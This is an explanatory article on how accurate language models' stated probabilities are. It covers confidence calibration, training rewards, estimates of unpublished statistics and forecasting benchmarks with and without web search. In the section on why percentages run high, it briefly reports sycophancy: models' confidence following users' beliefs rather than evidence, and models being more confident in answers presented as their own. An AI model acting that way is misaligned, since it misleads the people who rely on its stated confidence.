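The model solved nine open conjectures, but the probabilities it gave were far off. Their Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better. Giving 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and giving 10% every time about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof. It reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to inequalities that it could not prove.

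The order of the probabilities was more useful. When a solved conjecture was compared with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. Four of the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more were solved, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones. But nine solutions is a small sample, and some were related. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so these two arguments could account for much of the result.

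The way the model selected the conjectures probably widened the gap between 62% and 10%. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems it rated above 50% will include many it rated too high and leave out those it rated too low. Nobody tested the problems it rated below 50%, so the size of this effect is unknown. Something similar may happen when a model chooses which claims to include in an article.

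A "70%" given before an attempt also means something different from a "70%" attached to a finished answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that a particular answer is right from the model's success rate over many attempts at the same question. If the model succeeds in 70% of attempts, the ideal figure for its ability is 70%, but the ideal figure for each finished answer is 100% or 0%, because that answer is either right or wrong. Saying 70% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.21 against the individual answers and 0 against the success rate. The difference is the variance of the outcomes, 0.7 × 0.3, and Yang and colleagues prove that this relation holds in general, averaged over the questions.

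### Why the percentages run high

One explanation concerns how developers score models. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing always pays. Anthropic's net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones. An answer with probability p of being right then earns

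p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, so a guess pays only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer cost three points, the threshold would be 75%.

This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not directly why it writes 98% next to the answer. Part of the reason may be the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the common scheme, in which the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. A confident error then earns the same reward as a hesitant one, and training does nothing to make the stated percentage accurate. The paper reports that this kind of training often makes calibration worse.

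Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that training on human ratings can make models more sycophantic, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. They also report that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so at least one of the two percentages must be wrong.

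None of this makes overconfidence inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 went through post-training too, and its percentages on *ConfidenceBench* were slightly too low.

### A small stock of round numbers

Models use very few different percentages. Qwen3-32B gives 95% for more than half of its answers, which makes its stated confidence hard to use. Suppose a model gives 95% for 60 of 100 answers and lower figures for the rest. Someone who can act on only 30 answers can't use the percentages to pick the most reliable ones, because all 60 have the same figure.

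The clustering can also distort research. A common test discards the least confident answers step by step and plots the accuracy of the rest. In the example, there are no real data between keeping all 60 of the top answers and keeping none. A researcher can draw a sloping line across that gap, which credits the model with distinctions it did not make, or keep the curve flat until the next real point. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the flat curve, having found that this choice alone could move one method from best to worst. That method asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree.

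With that version, weighting the written digits by their token probabilities gave the best results. It raised the area under the curve by a modest 2.3 points over the plain stated percentage, without extra computation. A reader of the finished text can't do this weighting, because the text doesn't include the token probabilities.

Models also give a narrow range of answers when asked for a random number or a random city. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained twelve open models to draw numbers from specified probability distributions. On types of distribution not used in training, the error fell by a median factor of two to four, though some models became worse at arithmetic. This shows that training can make models less likely to repeat a few numbers, but not that it would make their stated confidence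 more accurate, which is a different skill.

### When only the wording changes

A model's confidence in an answer should stay the same when somebody rephrases the question and the answer doesn't change. It should usually change when the answer does. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested both requirements on eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, with four sets of factual questions. They compared ten ways of estimating confidence, including asking the model for it.

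Researchers measured the effect of wording by putting the same question in several formats, keeping the replies that meant the same thing, and taking the standard deviation of the confidence. If a model gives 85%, 90% and 95% for the same answer, the standard deviation is about four percentage points. Most of the methods gave steady confidence when the format changed or the model phrased the same answer differently, but they did poorly at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings.

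A model that always writes 95% would be perfectly steady, so steadiness is weak evidence of reliability. Xia and colleagues also ran a simulation showing that standard scores can look excellent even when a confidence estimate ignores the answer it is attached to. They created questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and an estimator that used only the question. If answers to a question had a 70% chance of being right, the estimator gave all ten of them 70%, including the wrong ones. Its calibration error was still only 0.01, and its AUROC was 0.83. A model's stated "90%" may similarly reflect how easy the question looks and depend little on the particular answer.

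Larger changes to the surrounding text can have a larger effect, at least on token probabilities, as Kim and Kang's experiment showed.

The models that Xia and colleagues tested are fairly old, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that judge the faithfulness of a text. The verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their stated confidence better than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The newer models were therefore more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

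### Training that rewards accurate confidence

Since ordinary rewards ignore the stated percentage, an obvious remedy is to include it. Damani and colleagues at MIT did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is

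R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards a right answer and the second is a Brier penalty. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% scores 0.64 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.60 and stating 50% scores 0.55. These differences are small, but they can have an effect in training over many examples.

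With an honest q, the average reward is p², so the model still gains by finding the answer that is most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty also favours honesty, but it has no upper limit. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even with an honest confidence. The model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets 0. The Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1, removes this incentive.

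Damani and colleagues report that the method substantially improved calibration while accuracy stayed strong, both on the kinds of question used in training and others. It also beat separate classifiers that assign a confidence to each answer afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in the same comparison.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, give a reason for caution about models' confidence on new kinds of question. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked the models' true accuracy. In other domains it tracked consistency instead, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training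 and carried over between datasets, while the ability to track accuracy came later and stayed limited to questions close to the training data.

The two results are compatible. If a model's consistent answers are right more often than its inconsistent ones, a percentage based on consistency can improve calibration on unfamiliar questions. That percentage will still be too high when a model has learned something false and would give the same wrong answer every time. The set-ups also differ, since Damani's models reasoned about the question before stating their confidence, while Yax's predicted their accuracy before answering. But readers most need a warning about consistent errors, and Yax and colleagues suggest that calibration training may not give models a general ability to detect them.

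### From confidence in an answer to a percentage about the world

If a model writes that 27% of adults in some country smoke, a confidence test would assess a second percentage, the model's stated chance that the 27% is correct. An article with an uncited estimate usually contains only the first percentage. Even a perfectly calibrated model could produce a poor estimate here, because its low confidence would appear only in the second percentage, which the reader never sees. The second percentage would also need to specify how close to the true figure the estimate must be to count as correct. The same model might give a 90% chance that its estimate is within ten percentage points and only a 20% chance that it is within one.

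Forecasts are closer to what these tests measure. A 70% chance that a merger will go through amounts to 70% confidence in the answer "yes", so overconfidence about answers is a reason to distrust forecasts near 0% or 100%. But the answer to a factual question may have been in the model's training data, unlike the outcome of a future merger. The open conjectures are more like the merger in this respect, and the gap there was 51 percentage points, compared with about 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol's highly confident answers in the agent test.

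The accuracy of a stated confidence depends on which model wrote it. When GPT-5.6 Sol gives a confidence of 98% on questions like those in the agent test, its answer is right about 82% of the time. Subtracting 16 points from every model's percentages would be a mistake, because Claude Opus 4.6's figures on *ConfidenceBench* are already slightly too low and would become much less accurate.

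## Estimating real statistics without looking them up

An estimated smoking rate is easy to check against official statistics, but the model may have read those statistics during training, in which case the test measures its memory. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *OPENESTIMATE* by calculating 178 statistics, most of which have probably never been published.

The job data came from the recruitment site Glassdoor, the company funding data from the PitchBook database, and the health records from NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. NHANES interviews and examines about 5,000 people a year, according to Duke University's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey*.

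The procedure chooses up to three characteristics at random, such as having diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. It keeps the records that match and averages some quantity over them, such as body weight. It skips groups with too few records. It also skips groups whose average is close to the overall average, so a model can't do well by repeating the overall figure. This gave 74 statistics on health, 61 on funding and 43 on salaries. Nineteen of the 178 are plain averages over a whole dataset, which a model could have memorised. For the rest, it has to reason from related knowledge, such as how weight differs between people with and without diabetes.

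### From a question to a score

The models answer with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the average, given before they see any records. Under the instructions, the model must list relevant facts, propose at least three combinations of a best guess and a spread, and choose one. The spread must represent uncertainty about the average, not variation between individuals.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. The model answers with a bell curve centred on 92 kg with a standard deviation of 4 kg, which implies a probability of about 95% that the average lies between 84 and 100 kg. The matching records average 96 kg, so the model's error is 4 kg.

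Renda and colleagues compare that error with the error of somebody who has no knowledge of the subject but can draw a few matching records at random. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 22 kg, the average of five records will typically miss by

0.8 × 22 / √5 ≈ 7.9 kg

so the model wins. Thirty records would miss by only about 3.2 kg, and the model would lose. The two would be level at about 19 records.

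The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the true value than the records did. The lower three rows compare the model's prior combined with the same records against the records alone.

| | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, prior alone | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Funding, prior alone | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Health, prior alone | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
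| Salaries, prior plus records | 71.4% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| Funding, prior plus records | 69.6% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Health, prior plus records | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |

On funding, o4-mini won 31 of the 61 comparisons against five records and 31 against thirty. This is probably due more to the records than to the model, because a few enormous deals can dominate average funding. A sample of thirty companies will often contain none of those deals, so it may not be much better than a sample of five.

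### What "worth about five samples" means

Renda and colleagues say in summary that a model's prior is worth about five samples from the data. This is a fair overall average, though perhaps slightly low for o4-mini. When each field is weighted by its number of statistics, o4-mini won about 57% of comparisons against five records and 47% against ten. But the results varied widely between fields. By this measure, its guesses about salaries were worth fewer than five records, and those about health between ten and twenty.

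If the true share of people with some condition is 30%, an estimate made from five people by the paper's method will be off by 12 percentage points on average. With thirty people, it would be off by about 6. A percentage from a model that is "worth five samples" therefore gives a rough idea of how common something is, but is too imprecise to distinguish 25% from 35%.

The yardstick is also easier to beat than it seems when a condition is rare. The method starts by treating every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary people to the sample, one with the condition and one without. If 3% of people have the condition, a sample of five will usually include nobody who has it, and the method then estimates one in seven, or 14%. A model can do better than that just by knowing that the condition is rare.

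In another respect, the records have an unfair advantage. NHANES deliberately includes extra people from some groups, and Colorado State University's *Course Datasets* explains that anyone using the raw data has to apply survey weights to correct for this. Renda and colleagues describe taking a plain average. Their "true" value may therefore differ from the real average among US adults, and a model that knew the real average could score worse than five records drawn from the same unrepresentative sample.

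The models look less accurate when judged by average error than by win rate. Most had average errors no smaller than those of estimates from five records, and some did significantly worse. The two measures can disagree because the win rate ignores how much a model wins or loses by. If a model misses by 2 points on three questions and by 40 on a fourth, it wins three times out of four against a method that always misses by 8, but its average error is 11.5. The paper's formula also averages raw errors before comparing them, so in the health data a miss of 20 units of cholesterol counts a hundred times as much as a miss of 20 percentage points, which is recorded as 0.2.

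The continuous ranked probability score depends on the spread of the prior as well as its centre. On this score, o4-mini did 17% worse than five records on health, where it had won 74% of the comparisons. It was about level on funding, and its score was 2.4 times as bad on salaries. For someone reading a single uncited figure, the occasional large miss matters more than the win rate, because nothing in the text will show which figures are far off.

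### Whether the models knew how wrong they were

If the priors were calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution. More than a quarter did for every model family and in all three fields, so the models' estimates tended to be too high. On funding, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, so those priors were too narrow as well.

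For the best models, at least 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the model's estimate for salaries and health, and within three for funding. With well-calibrated bell curves, about 95% would fall within two standard deviations and 99.7% within three, so the models were moderately overconfident.

A wide prior should mean that a large error is more likely. This was true to some extent for the health data, but for salaries and funding the models' uncertainty did not reliably indicate how accurate they were.

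Renda and colleagues also tried different settings on o4-mini and GPT-4o. Changing the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) or how they asked for the prior did not meaningfully affect accuracy, but the last of these did affect calibration. Asking GPT-4o for percentiles instead of a mean and a spread improved its calibration, mainly by making it less certain.

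All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and o4-mini, the newest from OpenAI among them, came out in April 2025.

### Newer models

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics about health, jobs and personality and give a 95% interval for each. They again chose figures that do not appear verbatim in published sources. For example, the models estimated what percentage of Americans in 2017–2018 said they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives.

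Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, or about 9 percentage points for a true share of 40%. At high reasoning effort, the median error was 21% for Gemini 3 Pro, 37% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. At low effort, Gemini's median error was 16%, but that excludes the fifth of the questions to which it gave no valid answer, and the ones it did answer tended to be easier. Across all the models, more reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates.

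The models' 95% intervals were much worse than their estimates, containing the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort. Hobor and colleagues could correct this by comparing some of a model's answers with the truth and widening the remaining intervals accordingly. They say the intervals need to be two to five times wider, but their formula extends them two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times as wide. For an estimate of 27%, an interval of 25% to 29% would widen to at least 19% to 35% and at most 7% to 47%.

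The OpenEstimate priors were less overconfident than this, although the models were older. OpenEstimate's long instructions may be the reason, since they make a model consider several spreads before choosing one, whereas Hobor and colleagues asked only for three numbers. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) also reports low coverage on questions that call for Fermi estimates, with coverage often levelling off well below the target even when the stated confidence kept rising.

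The two studies differ on the direction of the errors. Renda and colleagues found that models generally overestimated, but on the NHANES questions in the newer study, the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. The questions also differ, since OpenEstimate includes many averages of quantities such as weight and funding, while the NHANES comparison covers only percentages. The newer result suggests being especially suspicious of a low percentage for a common health condition. The models beat a constant guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases when the true share was below 20%, but in only 57.8% of cases when it was above 50%.

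Hobor and colleagues also let some of the models search the web when answering 25 questions from each dataset. The median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was preliminary and used statistics that were deliberately hard to find. The models may have found figures for similar groups and used those in place of their own estimates. These results are not a reason to avoid looking up published statistics, such as a smoking rate from a statistics office.

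### Percentages for narrow groups

Models often give percentages for quite specific groups, such as the chance of diabetes for a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29. This example comes from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with ten US datasets on health, work, education, spending and crime.

Plečko and colleagues score a model 0 if it does no better than a crude guess, such as giving every answer the same chance, and 100 if its figures are statistically indistinguishable from the data. A score of 41 means the model's error is 59% as large as the crude guess's. When they asked models directly for a probability, the best average scores were 41 for groups defined by one characteristic and 33 for groups defined by two to five. When they instead used the probabilities that the models assigned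 to the answers "yes" and "no", the best scores were 22 and 17.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were also tested on 63 of the harder tasks, where they beat the open models. But someone who gave the true overall average for every group, ignoring age, sex and everything else, would have scored 46, higher than any of the models. For models of that generation, a reader would on average have done better to look up the overall rate and ignore the model's adjustments for the particular person. Newer and larger models may well adjust better.

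### A guess as a starting point

A prior that is less accurate than the data can still improve an estimate based on them. In the salary questions, o4-mini alone beat thirty records only 8.7% of the time, yet combining its prior with the records beat the records alone 70.5% of the time. The combination weights each source by its precision. For a bell-shaped prior with centre m and standard deviation s, and n records with average x̄ and standard deviation σ, the combined estimate is

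(m/s² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²).

In the invented weight example, suppose that thirty records average 99 kg, which is 3 kg too high. The model's estimate of 92 kg is 4 kg too low. The two sources count almost equally, so the combined estimate is 95.5 kg, which is 0.5 kg too low. If the records had averaged 93 kg, which is 3 kg too low, including the model's estimate would have made the combined estimate slightly less accurate than the records alone.

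The prior should matter less as the number of records grows, and in the health data it no longer helped by thirty records. In the funding data, the win rate instead rose as records were added. Perhaps small samples that missed the largest deals gave averages that were too low, and priors that tended to be high moved them in the right direction. The win rate doesn't measure how much closer the combined estimates were.

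Statisticians have begun to use models this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes drawing priors from a language model for predictions in fields where data are scarce and experts' time is expensive. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the practice with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price from features such as floor area. The model guesses how strongly each feature affects the outcome, and the guesses are then updated using the data. Zou and Liu compared this approach with the best of several standard methods that start by assuming no effect.

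When each problem had only 20 data points, Gemini's guesses improved predictions on six of 18 outside problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. They made little difference on eight and made predictions worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data with descriptions that did not match how the data was generated, which would have misled a knowledgeable human too. Memory of the particular records can't explain all of the successes, because the guesses also helped on New York home sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen. There they reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 sales and 2.2% with 50, but no longer helped with 100.

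Zou and Liu also made up three problems from known formulas, such as the one for pressure loss in a pipe, and described the setting to Gemini without giving the formula. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and recognised the irrelevant variables, but it misjudged the sizes of the effects. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, likewise found that models could suggest the right direction for an association but were too confident about the details. An uncited claim that something "raises the risk by 40%" may therefore be good evidence that the risk increases but poor evidence of how much.

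Asking a model the same question again does little to improve its estimate. In Zou and Liu's tests, the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer, because the answers shared nearly all of their errors. Claude's and Gemini's errors were also strongly correlated, at 0.89 to 0.99, so a similar figure from a second model adds little support. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and colleagues) proposes taking the median of several guesses for questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. A median can remove the scatter between guesses, but if a model always underestimates the size of the cup, the median will also be too low.

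Renda and colleagues used a formula to combine the priors with the records, which is advisable for anyone who wants the same benefit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models answering without a reasoning step failed to update their probabilities accurately when given new data, even in simple cases where a short calculation gives the right answer.

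## Forecasting events without searching for news

People can score a forecast, such as a 70% chance that a merger will go through, once the outcome is known. But most of the best-known forecasting results for language models come from systems that search for news before answering. A model that writes "70% likely" in an essay may be relying only on training data that ended months earlier.

### How ForecastBench works

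*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made up only of questions about the future, so no training data can contain the answers. Some, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. For the others, called dataset questions, software fills in templates using regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of protests. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples from the round of 28 September 2025. One question was whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026, and another was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later.

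A new round of 500 questions, half of each kind, appears every two weeks. The forecaster gives a probability for each, and the organisers calculate a Brier score once the answer is known. Until a market question is settled, the original scoring uses the latest crowd forecast in place of the outcome.

For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered a sample of 200 questions in July 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121 (lower is better). The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, but its prompt included the current market price for market questions. Without the price, its best score was 0.136.

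Newer models answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered, so the organisers now adjust each score for difficulty. They also convert it to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect forecasts get 100 and a constant 50% gets 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70.

### Standings in the summer of 2026

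In July 2026 the organisers announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top AI system, from the company Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The data therefore don't show a difference, but they don't establish that there is none.

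The superforecasters' median was still first overall that month, with a Brier Index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that on 11 August the system Cassi-2026-05-10 led 76.6 to 75.6 on market questions alone.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting, objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone. Karger and colleagues did let participants see and discuss each other's forecasts halfway through, but the age of the human forecasts is a weakness.

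Comparisons with human forecasters in 2026 also show a small gap. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

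*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes how an earlier version of Cassi's system generated search queries, retrieved recent articles and combined forecasts from several models. If the result differed greatly from the market price, another model could revise it. Such a system's ranking is therefore poor evidence of how reliable an uncited "70%" is from a model that did none of this.

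### The same model with and without news

News made almost no difference in the first ForecastBench round. With the same prompt and no market prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.136 without news and 0.139 with it, GPT-4o scored 0.143 and 0.144, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.147 and 0.152. Lower scores are better, so all three did very slightly worse with news. Karger and colleagues used a retrieval system that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024, in which a model writes search queries, discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. Halawi's team had found that models such as GPT-4, when simply asked for a forecast, were much less accurate than human crowds.

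Newer models benefit more from search. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether the first estimate of Britain's second-quarter growth would exceed 0.6%. Each model answered once without tools and again with a search tool that returned only pages published before that date. The table converts their results back to Brier scores.

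| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Search lowered the score by 0.031 on average, which roughly doubled the models' advantage over always answering 50%. Without search, even Claude Opus 5.5 did only about as well as a calibrated forecaster who answers every question with either 28% or 72%. Training a model specifically to give calibrated probabilities can't supply news it hasn't seen, and two other models trained this way scored close to always answering 50% when used without search.

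Without search, all eight models did worse than the market on 54 questions that had a Polymarket price. With search, six of them scored within three points of the market on the Brier Index, some above and some below.

Models with a search tool don't always use it much. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and improved less than most of the others, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and improved the most. Search can also make forecasts worse. On 11 questions, the models' average score was better than always answering 50% without search but worse with it, while the reverse happened on 41. On another 76, they did worse than 50% with or without search. In one case, the published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, and models that found them repeated the error.

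The choice of search service also affects forecast accuracy. In *ForecastGym* (2026), changing the service moved one Gemini model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models tested.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how much fresh news helps. GPT-5.5 answered 330 open-ended questions about events between January and March 2026 and could revise its answers as the simulated days passed. Its top answer was right 24.8% of the time when new articles arrived daily, and 17.9% of the time when new articles stopped on the first day, though it could still search more than seven million older ones.

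A market price can help more than news does. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own test models on identical market questions. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. GPT-4.5 came close to doing that, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) hides the price from its models because it found that every model given the price ended up near the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it.

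### Whether the forecasts are too high or too low

With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one point of each other on the Brier Index, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. Search reduced the calibration error of seven of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. The error of the eighth, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 0.125 to 0.139, although its overall score improved.

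Without news, calibration depends on the model and the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports strong calibration for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 on politics and geopolitics, and larger errors for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on entertainment and technology. Cassi's developers used GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 with search, and found the forecasts calibrated well enough that they did not correct them.

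Small models can greatly overestimate how often events happen. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small Qwen model without news gave 500 events an average chance of 33%, but only 15% happened. With news and the same basic prompt, the average rose to 49%. The model's calibration errors, 0.18 without news and 0.34 with it, match the gaps between these averages and 15%, so nearly all of the error was overestimation. News slightly improved how well the model ranked events by likelihood, but made its percentages much less accurate.

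On open-ended questions, larger models have been overconfident too. Goel and colleagues let each model list up to five outcomes with probabilities. If p is the probability it gave to what really happened (0 if that wasn't on its list), the score is

2p − Σpᵢ², summed over the listed outcomes.

A model that makes no prediction scores 0. If a model's probabilities were calibrated, its average score would equal the average of Σpᵢ², which can't be negative. Every model except GPT-5.5 started below zero, including Claude Opus 4.6, so their probabilities were too high. When GPT-5.5's top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of cases, which Goel and colleagues also take as a sign of overconfidence. This is weaker evidence, because even a calibrated forecaster gets half of its 50% predictions wrong.

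There is less evidence that models are underconfident. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system at one point gave a September 2025 cut in US interest rates a probability of less than 90%, while superforecasters stayed at 100%. The cut happened, but one event can't show that the system's estimate was too low.

### Leaked answers and easy questions

Researchers can test a new model much faster on events that have already happened, but the model may have read about the outcomes. Karger and colleagues give the question "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023" as an example. It is a fair test for a model whose training data end before the end of 2023, but a later model might remember the answer. The stated end date of the training data may also be wrong, and post-training can add later facts. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after 1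 July 2026, the date of the questions. The models' weak scores without search suggest that they generally didn't know the outcomes, though they may have known a few.

A forecasting question can also contain its own answer. Wang and colleagues cite OpenForesight, a set of questions that a model wrote from news articles. More than 40% of the selected questions included the answer in their text before OpenForesight's creators edited them.

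Easy questions, such as those about rare events, improve scores even when nothing leaks. The small Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.159 without news, but answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than every model in that test. Market prices scored 0.074. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. The difficulty adjustment helps compare forecasters on such questions.

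### Percentages that no event can settle

Many percentages in reference works have no date or outcome attached, and a more precise question sometimes helps. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger wanted to know whether a project to end colds and similar infections would succeed, and asked a forecasting system whether the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. The system's forecast of 7% came with the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely count colds and that the pandemic distorted the starting figures, so even in 2040 nobody may be able to tell whether the rate has halved.

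"Reduces risk by 40–60%" is harder to settle because it compares two situations. Suppose that a safety measure lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%. The reduction is

1 − 0.05/0.10 = 50%.

People can observe what happens with the measure or without it, but not both. If the world adopts it, the chance of no disaster is 95% if the measure works as claimed and 90% if it does nothing, so the absence of a disaster would be almost no evidence about whether it works.

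A claim without a date can sometimes still be settled. Researchers can test whether smoke alarms reduce deaths by 50% by comparing many homes with and without them. Company records could likewise settle the Longterm Wiki's claim of a 40–60% cut in evaluation time. Undated claims about rare or unique events are hard to settle because nobody has comparable cases to count.

Good forecasting scores are still some evidence about such claims, because estimating a reduction in risk takes some of the same skills as forecasting, such as choosing a suitable base rate and weighing conflicting reports. A model with a good record on many subjects deserves more trust here than one with a bad record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. It presents the question as how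 much their skill declines on less familiar kinds of forecast.

The evidence so far suggests the decline can be large. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts the blogger interviewed expected gradual improvement. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show a measure's effect, because places that adopt the measure may differ in other ways from those that don't.

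In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored worse at assessing scientific evidence than they would have by always answering 50%. Extra training improved other models' calibration, and the improvement carried over to new fields, but their ability to tell strong evidence from weak did not.

Small errors also matter more when a model estimates how much a measure reduces a risk than when it forecasts the risk itself. If a measure cuts a risk from 10% to 5%, a model whose two probabilities are each off by two percentage points could put the reduction at 12.5% (from 8% to 7%) or 75% (from 12% to 3%). A two-point error would barely affect a Brier score, so a model could match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be unable to distinguish a measure that halves a risk from one that hardly changes it.

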